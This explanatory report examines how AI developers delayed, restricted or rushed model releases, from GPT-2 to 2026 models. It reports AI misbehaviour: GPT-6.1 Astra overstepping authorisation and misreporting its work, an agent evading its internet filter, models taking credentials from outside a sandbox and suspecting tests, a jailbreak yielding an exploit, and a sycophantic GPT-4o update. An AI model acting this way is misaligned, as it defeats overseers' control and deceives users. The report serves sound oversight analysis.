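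Researchers could also test this by recording each time a developer tightens or loosens a safety rule, then counting how many others follow within a year. So far, there are examples in both directions. Embedded evaluators spread from Anthropic to OpenAI almost at once. Clauses that loosen a company's duties because of its competitors appeared at OpenAI in April 2025 and at Anthropic ten months later.

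A company's spending on safety is harder to fake than its promises. About 6 per cent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. By the end of November, the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, as Mynavi News reports in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026). The company has about 5,300 employees, so 100 is roughly 2 per cent of its staff. If the shares of computing power and staff devoted to safety keep growing even in quarters when a rival has the better AI system, the pressure to release is weaker than the racing model suggests.

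## Releases that were withheld, delayed or narrowed

Some developers have held back models despite these pressures. Outsiders know their reasons mostly from the companies themselves, and a delay can have other causes, such as a shortage of computers or an unfinished product.

### Delays and staged releases

OpenAI announced the text-writing model GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it for fake news, spam and impersonation. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, insisted that the world needed time to prepare, according to Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic’s new AI model?* (2026). OpenAI released four sizes of the model over almost nine months.

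| Date in 2019 | Size (numbers the model learned in training) |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

When OpenAI decided to withhold the full version of GPT-2, it had samples of what the model could write but no cases of real misuse. During the delay, researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's text. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10, only slightly higher than the 6.72 for the next largest. OpenAI also found no strong evidence that anyone was misusing the smaller versions, so it released the full one.

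By then the delay was protecting people less than OpenAI had hoped, because in August two Brown University graduates had published their own copy of the full-sized model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. Critics suspected that OpenAI had called GPT-2 dangerous for publicity. But outsiders could at least study the smaller versions and judge the danger for themselves, which is impossible when a company keeps a whole model private.

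In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training the first Claude and decided not to release it. Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, wanted to avoid starting a race, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*. He was at least as concerned about how competitors would react as about anything the model did in tests. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023. The decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, according to TIME. Amodei suspects he was right but says "it's not totally clear-cut". This account comes from him and his senior staff. Anthropic had only about 50 employees and might have struggled to serve millions of users anyway, so it may have given up less than it seems.

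OpenAI finished training GPT-4 that same August and spent seven months on outside testing and further training before releasing it on 14 March 2023. It then reported that GPT-4 was 82 per cent less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for forbidden content. OpenAI also asked expert forecasters whether the launch would speed up the race between AI companies. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this effect, but OpenAI did not delay the launch further.

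It is hard to say how much of the seven months was a delay for safety. A newly trained text predictor needs months of work before it is a useful product, and the training that teaches it to follow instructions also teaches it to refuse some of them. Some of the public also got access before the seven months were over, when Microsoft put an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in February.

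Meta delayed its Muse model for several months in 2026 to do safety and security work, but this delay is even harder to assess. Mark Zuckerberg cited it while arguing that companies don't need a coordinated slowdown, so he had a reason to present it as responsible behaviour. Meta would also have needed to fix a model that ignores its instructions before launching it, whether or not anyone there was worried about the public.

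### Extra safeguards instead of a delay

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. The company's evaluators had found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. In one trial, participants drafted plans for obtaining such a weapon, and those using Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company's modelling suggested that someone could try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu with the model's help.

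Anthropic applied AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections from its safety framework, to Opus 4. It hadn't established that the model was dangerous enough to require them, but it couldn't rule that out. The protections include filters that block help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and tighter security against theft of the model's weights. Customers got the model on launch day with the filters in place.

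Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* objected that Anthropic had broken a promise. In 2023, the company had committed to define the next safety level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. It had promised both capability thresholds and "warning sign evaluations", which are tests that show when a model is nearing a threshold. Its policy in May 2025 had thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed tests. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels work.

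The broken promise shows that Anthropic could change the conditions for a release between one model and the next. The change was easy to miss because, according to Obsolete, Anthropic didn't mention it explicitly in its main list of revisions, although it did in a marked-up copy of the policy. The promise was about preparing for later models, so breaking it doesn't show that the safeguards on Opus 4 were too weak.

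OpenAI took a similar precaution two months later with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as if it could. One program checked whether a conversation was about biology, and a second, slower one judged whether the answer was dangerous. OpenAI could also suspend the accounts of people who tried to misuse the agent. It announced the agent on 17 July 2025 and began releasing it to paying subscribers that day.

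Both companies raised the concern themselves and relied mostly on their own tests, with some help from outside specialists. In a later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, models from that summer gave novices little measurable help with virus work. This suggests that the companies may have been more careful than necessary, though the trial was too small to settle the question. Too much caution of this kind does little harm, because the filters mainly inconvenience biologists and the company doesn't lose a day of sales.

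### Models for selected users

Anthropic gave up more by restricting Claude Mythos Preview, because much of the model's value lay in the ability that worried the company. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that the model was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a general release. It had found severe flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first.

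Anthropic built the model, ran the tests and benefited from the impression that its product was extraordinary. Mint nevertheless took the warning seriously, partly because Apple, the Linux Foundation and even Google, a direct competitor, joined the project and could see for themselves whether the model found real flaws. Anthropic also had a commercial interest, because after paying the first $100 million of the costs, it planned to charge participants five times as much for Mythos as for Opus, its previous top model. That price suggests that Mythos was expensive to run, so Anthropic might not have had enough computing power to offer it to everyone.

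Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, after a nine-week wait. It uses the same underlying model as the newer Mythos 5 but has additional safeguards. The restriction on the first Mythos may not have fully worked. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Anthropic's policy, claims that a group of users on the chat service Discord gained access to the model on the first day.

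There is some evidence that the head start helped defenders. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said in November that his team had worked with Anthropic all year to secure the Firefox browser, and that each round left "fewer, subtler bugs to find". He was praising a new Anthropic model, Mythos 5.2, which he said roughly doubled the discovery figures of the one before it (quoted in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). Defenders may therefore need a new head start with each generation of models.

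When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it limited access to the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers and gave everyone else a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. It did so because, by its own assessment, Astra could find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human guidance.

The UK AI Security Institute later provided some outside evidence that the concern was reasonable. It found that in simulations, Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks on a software supply chain, which involve tampering with a program that other people will install. Refusing customers' requests reduces misuse, but nobody had requested the attacks in these simulations. Preventing such attacks also requires the model to respect limits on its own initiative.

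Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and at first gave access only to selected users. This is weaker evidence of safety concerns than the other two cases, because developers also restrict early access to find bugs or when they lack computing capacity. The restriction didn't delay the rest of the Gemini 4 family for long. Google rolled out four of its frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count.

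### The order against Fable 5

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government forced the company to take it offline. The Commerce Department issued the order, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, on 12 June 2026. It required an export licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

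The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, discovered it. Amazon invests in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason to want Fable 5 to succeed.

Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws. The model had found a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that requiring this of everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

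The company's first account understated the problem. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify flaws and, in one case, to provide an exploit, a working method of attack. Anthropic maintained that the researchers' method gave no access to Mythos's special abilities. That may be true, but the safeguards still failed to block output that was closer to an attack than to a repair.

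The shutdown lasted 19 days. In late June, the government allowed selected US companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 began to return the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, and researchers from a testing centre at the Commerce Department had examined it. The government therefore did not insist on the impossible standard that Anthropic had feared, which was to show that no other technique would work.

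Some people suspected that the order had other motives. In March, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a term the government usually reserves for companies linked to foreign adversaries, and Anthropic had sued. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) describes the order as part of this wider conflict. Noqta (2026), citing Axios, adds that the administration had already tried and failed to block the public release of Mythos 5. If so, officials may have used the jailbreak as a pretext for doing what they already wanted.

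The government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 that June to a small group of trusted partners, a request that a grudge against Anthropic wouldn't explain. OpenAI complied but warned that this kind of oversight shouldn't become the norm.

The order was an unusual use of export law. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls it an escalation. Anthropic objected mainly to the procedure. The company thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Such a process would have required officials to put their evidence in writing before customers lost access.

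### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October, for complicated tasks done with little human help. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision, in an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that also gave safety standards as the reason.

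OpenAI's own safety team raised the concern after internal tests. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes carried on with a project without the user's permission, and it used external tools when that was unsafe. It also gave false accounts of its work, including what it had and hadn't done. OpenAI found more of this deceptive behaviour than in the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, which had been on the market for less than a month. OpenAI had presented GPT-6 Astra as better than its predecessors at staying within its instructions.

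Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for "staying within scope and authorisation" or for how it reports its work to the user. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) also quotes Jain as saying "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment.

The trade-off in this case was with persistence. Earlier models were sometimes "lazy", giving up when a task became difficult, and GPT-6.1 Astra did this less. But an agent that keeps trying will more often reach a point where it can only continue by doing something the user hasn't authorised. If it needs a file and doesn't have the password, for example, a lazy agent stops and says so, while a persistent one may go looking for the password. Training that rewards only finished tasks makes the second response more likely, and it also gives the agent a reason to claim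 success when it has failed.

Small faults matter more in long tasks. For example, if an agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance of overstepping its authority at each step, independent of earlier steps, it would have a 2 per cent chance of doing so at least once in a 20-step task and a 39 per cent chance in a 500-step task. An agent meant to work alone for hours must therefore be much more reliable at each step than a chatbot, and the user has fewer chances to notice a mistake. False reports from the agent make this worse because the user may rely on them to find out what happened.

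Outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short of the standard. Andrea Baronchelli told the Science Media Centre that the information released didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez said that OpenAI hadn't publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorisation, so he had to infer it. He thought these flaws could be serious if a model had access to real people's data and accounts.

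OpenAI had legal reasons to be careful, as well as the commercial problem of selling an agent that ignores its instructions. An experimental OpenAI model had already got into an Australian health database, and the company, which was reviewing what its newer models had done during testing, said it might find more incidents. If OpenAI had released a model that overstepped its authority in the company's own tests, customers whose accounts it damaged would have had a strong case against the company.

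Publicity is a less convincing explanation. OpenAI made the announcement the day before its annual developer conference, when it would normally want to promote new products. A show of caution may have helped its reputation after a summer of security incidents, but the company also had to admit that its newest model was more deceptive than the last. A shortage of computing power could also have delayed the launch, but OpenAI could have explained that without describing deceptive behaviour.

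Withholding Astra was easier for OpenAI because it had other new models to sell. It had unveiled GPT-6 Sol on 22 September and released GPT-6.1 Sol at about the time it shelved Astra, so it lost less than if it had stopped all its launches. The release of GPT-6.1 Sol also shows that the decision applied to a particular model, not to the whole 6.1 generation.

News reports variously described GPT-6.1 Astra as cancelled, shelved or paused. The differences matter because the base model, which pretraining produces, can remain usable even if the final model fails. OpenAI could train the same base model again, with rewards that favour asking permission and reporting honestly, and release the result under another name. Mint reported that OpenAI would work on safety and alignment before releasing "Astra or future models", which leaves this possibility open. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6.2 models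 seven weeks later, outsiders couldn't tell from the name alone whether they shared a base with the withheld model.

If OpenAI did retrain the base model, the decision delayed public access to an ability but didn't prevent it. That could still be a good result if the new training removed the tendency to overstep and didn't just teach the model to pass the tests it had failed. A record of which base each model uses would let outside evaluators repeat those tests on the model's successors.

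### Pauses in training

OpenAI interrupted training twice in the months around this decision. The first pause followed the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it forced OpenAI to pause training. On 18 August, OpenAI said that it had stopped, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment, and that it was still holding back its largest planned training run of this kind. That run began on 28 August, six days before the launch of GPT-6 Astra.

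On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around the filter meant to keep it offline and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half more hours to stop the run. It then halted other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The agent was an internal research model, not GPT-6.1 Astra, though the two stories appeared within days of each other.

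Anthropic also paused some training that summer, after its models took unauthorised actions during tests. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the pause affected unreleased models and lasted several weeks. Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its usual job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

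| Pause | Reason the company gave | What it stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | The Hugging Face attack | Reinforcement learning for deployment, and its largest planned run | Two weeks for the first; until 28 August for the second |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Unauthorised actions by its models in tests | Some training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An agent that got around its internet filter | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Until it had more safeguards |
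| Anthropic, November 2026 | Time to improve security and alignment; no incident | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |

The evidence behind the first three pauses is stronger than the evidence that they slowed the companies down. Hugging Face, for instance, had reported the attack itself. But only OpenAI and Anthropic know which training runs they stopped and what the computers did during the pauses. A company might use a two-week pause to repair equipment or run experiments it had already planned. The pauses also had little visible effect on what customers could buy. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 the day after it published the details of its summer pause.

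These are still real changes in how the companies work. For example, Anthropic's conditions for sending engineers back to their teams tie the end of a pause to a result instead of a date, and an outside evaluator could check whether the teams had met them.

### Six weeks at Anthropic

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was moving the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027. Unlike the earlier pauses, this delay was not prompted by an incident. Amodei said the company needed time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve alignment, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

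Anthropic described some of the work in enough detail for an embedded evaluator to check. It requires its most sensitive models to run on computers with tightly restricted access, and it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems. Where possible, it is replacing outside software with its own. It is also reviewing its training data and tasks to improve how its models behave. Smaller-scale research continues, so Anthropic may start the postponed run with better methods than it had in November.

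Before Amodei's essay, Anthropic had disclosed in its share prospectus of 26 October that it had postponed pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic presented the delay as a risk to investors in the prospectus, while Amodei presented it as leadership on safety. Amodei also gave alignment as a reason, which is absent from the passage in the prospectus.

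One critic on social media, quoted by Freedom Bunker, said that Anthropic had missed its schedule by six weeks and called it moral restraint. Outsiders can't rule this out, because they never saw the original schedule. Setting up secure computing systems for a large training run takes time, so part of the delay may have been unavoidable once the company decided to use them. Tech Trenches was generally scornful of the announcement but believes that Anthropic did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus is therefore better evidence that a delay happened than that Anthropic chose it purely for safety.

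### Did Anthropic also pause its releases?

Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the same essay announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's releases that month. On 9 November, it launched Claude Fable 5.2 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.2 for selected organisations. The two share an underlying model and were Anthropic's most powerful releases so far.

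Other reports describe a narrower pause. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, Anthropic has put off the general release of some of its frontier models until it is better at detecting and preventing misuse. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* likewise refers to delays in some launches. This account fits the facts better, since Mythos 5.2 isn't available to the general public and Anthropic may be holding back other models it hasn't named. Amodei wrote of costly delays in launching models both inside the company and commercially.

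Anthropic continued its business through November. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that the company cut the price of Fable from $10 to $8 per million input tokens. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing."

Three outside organisations, the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design, also tested the underlying model before the launch. In Anthropic's own test of more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment for running software), Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox 3.1 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. But the new models were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to suspect that they were being tested, which Anthropic admits makes their behaviour in real use harder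 to predict.

The filters on Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests in early use than those on Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the new filters are just as robust and make fewer mistakes. If so, Anthropic could release Fable 5.2 with less inconvenience to customers while holding back models for which the same filters weren't good enough. To show that the wider pause exists, Anthropic would have to tell an outside evaluator which models it is holding back, what their filters fail to catch, and when it would otherwise have released them.

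## Releases that went ahead over objections or unfinished tests

Developers have also released models against the advice of their own staff, or before finishing the tests and the paperwork. Companies rarely publish records of such decisions. Outsiders learn about them mostly from former employees and from journalists with unnamed sources, and occasionally from the company itself.

### Microsoft's test in India

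Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models before their first release. Microsoft lists GPT-4 among the models the board reviewed. In 2022, however, Microsoft tried an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India before the board had approved it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval. He said he had been told that the board did nothing to stop a wider launch even after it learned of the test. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had run a small trial with an early version. The missing approval is therefore well established, but the claim that the board did nothing still rests on what Kokotajlo heard from others.

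Microsoft's trial in India may have produced warnings about the new Bing before its launch. Fortune (2023) reported that users there had apparently encountered its strange chatbot months earlier. But Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020 with earlier models, so a complaint from India may have been about one of those.

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group in February 2023, and the chatbot soon told a newspaper columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine. Microsoft responded by limiting conversation length. The Wall Street Journal later reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had warned Microsoft to move more slowly because the model might give inaccurate or bizarre answers.

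OpenAI's directors may not have known what the joint safety board had approved. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the journalist Keach Hagey's book, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. Altman also didn't tell the directors about the test in India.

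Hagey relied on insiders' accounts, but Toner has spoken on the record. She said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Fortune (2024) quotes her as saying that those who dismissed him in 2023 "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us". OpenAI didn't reply to Fortune. Bret Taylor, who chairs the new board, told the podcast that an outside review had found that the dismissal was not due to worries about product safety.

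### Google's reviewers and Bard

Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public on 21 March 2023, six weeks after Microsoft announced the new Bing. The New York Times reported that two Google employees who reviewed AI products had recommended against the launch because Bard made inaccurate and dangerous statements. According to two unnamed people, the reviewers' director removed the recommendation from the review document and played down the risks. She said on the record that the reviewers weren't supposed to decide whether to launch Bard because it was an experiment, and that she had corrected mistakes in the document and listed more risks there.

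Bloomberg spoke to 18 current and former Google employees and saw internal documents. In one message, which nearly 7,000 colleagues viewed, an employee called Google's chatbot Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. Bard had given other employees advice on landing a plane and on scuba diving that could have killed someone who followed it. Google said responsible AI remained a priority.

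No such death is known. Google had called Bard an experiment and at first admitted only people on a waiting list in the United States and Britain. Few people would learn to dive from a chatbot alone, so the launch may have been defensible even though the reviewers were right about the answers. Removing their recommendation, if that happened, is harder to defend, because the executives who decided on the launch should have known that the reviewers opposed it.

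### Tests that have to fit the launch date

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Two months later, the Washington Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests into about a week and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. One source, from the team that ran the tests, said the team had completed them but the schedule had been too tight. An OpenAI spokesperson denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

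OpenAI's published assessment rated GPT-4o's risk as medium, the highest level at which its framework then allowed a release, so the tests didn't reveal a reason to stop. But a company that has already set a release date and planned a launch party will find it difficult to act on a bad result.

A fixed launch date also shortens testing most when a project is in trouble. Suppose a company plans four weeks of testing, but training overruns by three weeks. If the launch date stays the same, testers have one week left to examine a model that has already proved difficult. The company could avoid this by setting the launch for four weeks after the final version is ready.

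In April 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing eight unnamed people, that OpenAI now often gave staff and outside testers only days to test its models, down from months. One GPT-4 tester said that some of that model's dangerous abilities were found only after two months. Testers of o3, a new model, reportedly had less than a week. OpenAI's head of safety systems replied that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient.

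METR wrote that it tested o3 before its release in a relatively short time and with only simple software around the model. The comparison with GPT-4 somewhat overstates the change, since part of those earlier months went into further training. Automation can also save a lot of time when the tests already exist, because computers can run thousands of them overnight, but it helps much less with finding dangers nobody has written a test for.

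### The update that felt slightly off

OpenAI launched an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 despite its own testers' doubts, and the release went wrong. The company explains why it went ahead in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as an AI model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, often through flattery.

OpenAI had already made several large changes to GPT-4o's personality since the model's launch. For each update, it trains the model on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. This time it combined a number of changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward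 signal, which had limited sycophancy.

A simplified example shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose an answer's reward is a weighted average of its quality and its popularity. A candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for popularity, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on popularity | Reward for the candid answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.74 | 0.66 |
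| 30% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If two changes each add 10 percentage points to the weight on popularity, the candid answer still scores higher with either change alone, but with both, the model learns to flatter.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good. So did an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and the company compared their reactions. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users, and none of the tests required for launch tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model at length, which it calls "vibe checks". Some of them thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

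OpenAI then chose to launch the update, which had good scores, despite a few people's negative impressions. It hasn't named the person who made the decision. The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday the 27th, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

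Users found that ChatGPT praised almost any idea, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that it even supported delusions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a Bloomberg example in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and ChatGPT sent messages celebrating hunger. OpenAI called its decision to launch "the wrong call". The software developer Simon Willison found the company's first explanation thin, but he welcomed the longer one and compared it to a good report on a technical failure (Willison, 2025).

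The A/B test was a poor check because it measured user approval, which was much the same thing that training had rewarded. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on such a test, so the good result was weak evidence against the testers' doubts.

How much weight testers' doubts deserve depends on how often they have them about faulty updates and about sound ones. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 60 per cent of the faulty updates and 15 per cent of the sound ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has a 31 per cent chance of a serious fault. If users like flattering models at least as much as honest ones, a good A/B test result does not lower that chance. These numbers are invented, but a developer could get real ones by recording its testers' impressions before each launch and comparing them with what happened afterwards.

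At 31 per cent, delaying the update a few days to ask the testers what bothered them would have been well worth it. The update wasn't urgent, and roughly 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence of a problem is people's judgement. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Its decision 16 months later to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, which misreported its own work, fits the first promise, though that decision was easier in one respect because the company had test results to support it.

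Supporters of learning from use can reasonably cite this case, since the public found within days a fault that the tests had missed, and OpenAI could reverse the update. But the testers' unease had given the company a chance to find the fault before release.

### Safety reports that came later

A system card is most useful before people start relying on a model, but several developers published theirs weeks afterwards. The dates are public, so the evidence for these delays doesn't depend on unnamed sources.

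| Model or product | Release | First system card or model card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
| Deep research, a web research tool (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | None | – |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |

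Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in March, was still experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. But within days of the release, anyone could use the model in the free Gemini app. Critics found Google's first report on the model too short to judge the risks. Google later disclosed in a fuller report that the model had reached an early-warning level for cyberattack ability under the company's safety framework, which outside experts would have wanted to know at the time of release.

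In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking commitments that it and other companies had made at a summit in Seoul the year before. Google said it was keeping those commitments. Both positions are defensible because the companies promised to be transparent about their safety work but set no deadline for publishing it.

OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 didn't need a system card because it wasn't a frontier model. That rule is reasonable if a weaker model adds no new risk, but it lets the developer decide which models count as frontier models.

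The objections to Grok 4 came from employees of xAI's competitors, but anyone could check that the model had no system card. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's approach to safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the missing report reckless. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. The missing report therefore doesn't prove that xAI skipped testing, but outsiders couldn't evaluate the results because xAI hadn't published them.

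Microsoft was more cautious with Grok 4 than the model's developer, xAI. *Microsoft Slows Rollout of Elon Musk’s Grok 4 AI Model* (Harikrishnan, 2025) reports that Microsoft offered its cloud customers only a limited preview because of safety concerns. A company that sells another developer's model can insist on its own assessment, which gives it some of a regulator's power.

### Gaps that developers admitted in 2026

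Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 with a system card that described unfinished testing. According to the card, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had received an early version of the model on 24 January. Its output often included remarks that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without many more experiments, and it gave no formal assessment.

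Apollo didn't ask Anthropic to wait, but Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 twelve days after Apollo got access, without an answer to the question it had asked Apollo. Anthropic also disclosed that its engineers, under time pressure, had used the model to fix the software that tested it, and that a misaligned model could exploit such a role. It deserves credit for publishing this, since nobody outside the company would otherwise have known. The next step would be to decide before a launch which gaps in testing are serious enough to delay it.

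OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on the same day. As a precaution, it treated the model as having High cyber capability under its safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of leaving out the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the framework requires at that level. If so, OpenAI may have broken California's SB 53, which requires developers to follow their published frameworks.

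OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it intended the safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods, which it believed this model couldn't do. OpenAI may always have intended this, but a requirement is a weak check on a release if the developer clarifies it when the model is ready to launch.

### Who came to harm?

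There is no publicly known case of serious harm from the early Bing chatbot, Bard or Gemini 2.5 Pro, but there may be one from GPT-4o. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Newsmax's *AGs Warn OpenAI After Reports of Chatbot-Linked Deaths* (2025) reports that they also accused the company of putting profit above safety when it launched GPT-4o.

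The attorneys general of California and Delaware cited the boy's death in a letter to OpenAI. They also cited the case of a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly deepened his delusions. The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025) quotes Bret Taylor's reply that safety was the company's "highest priority". OpenAI announced parental controls the same week. By November 2026, at least eight states had sued the company over harm ChatGPT allegedly did to children and adults.

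If these allegations are true, spending longer on the same tests in May 2024 probably wouldn't have helped, since they were mostly about abilities such as cyberattacks and help with weapons. OpenAI wrote a year later that it hadn't focused on people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The testers would have needed to examine long conversations with vulnerable people. The boy died two weeks before the sycophantic update of April 2025, so restoring the previous version couldn't have removed any fault his parents allege.

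Harm in private conversations is also easy to miss. If a faulty update gave dangerous medical advice in one conversation in a million, and people had 500 million conversations with it before the company withdrew it, about 500 people would get the bad advice. They would be scattered over many countries, and few would find out that others had received it too.

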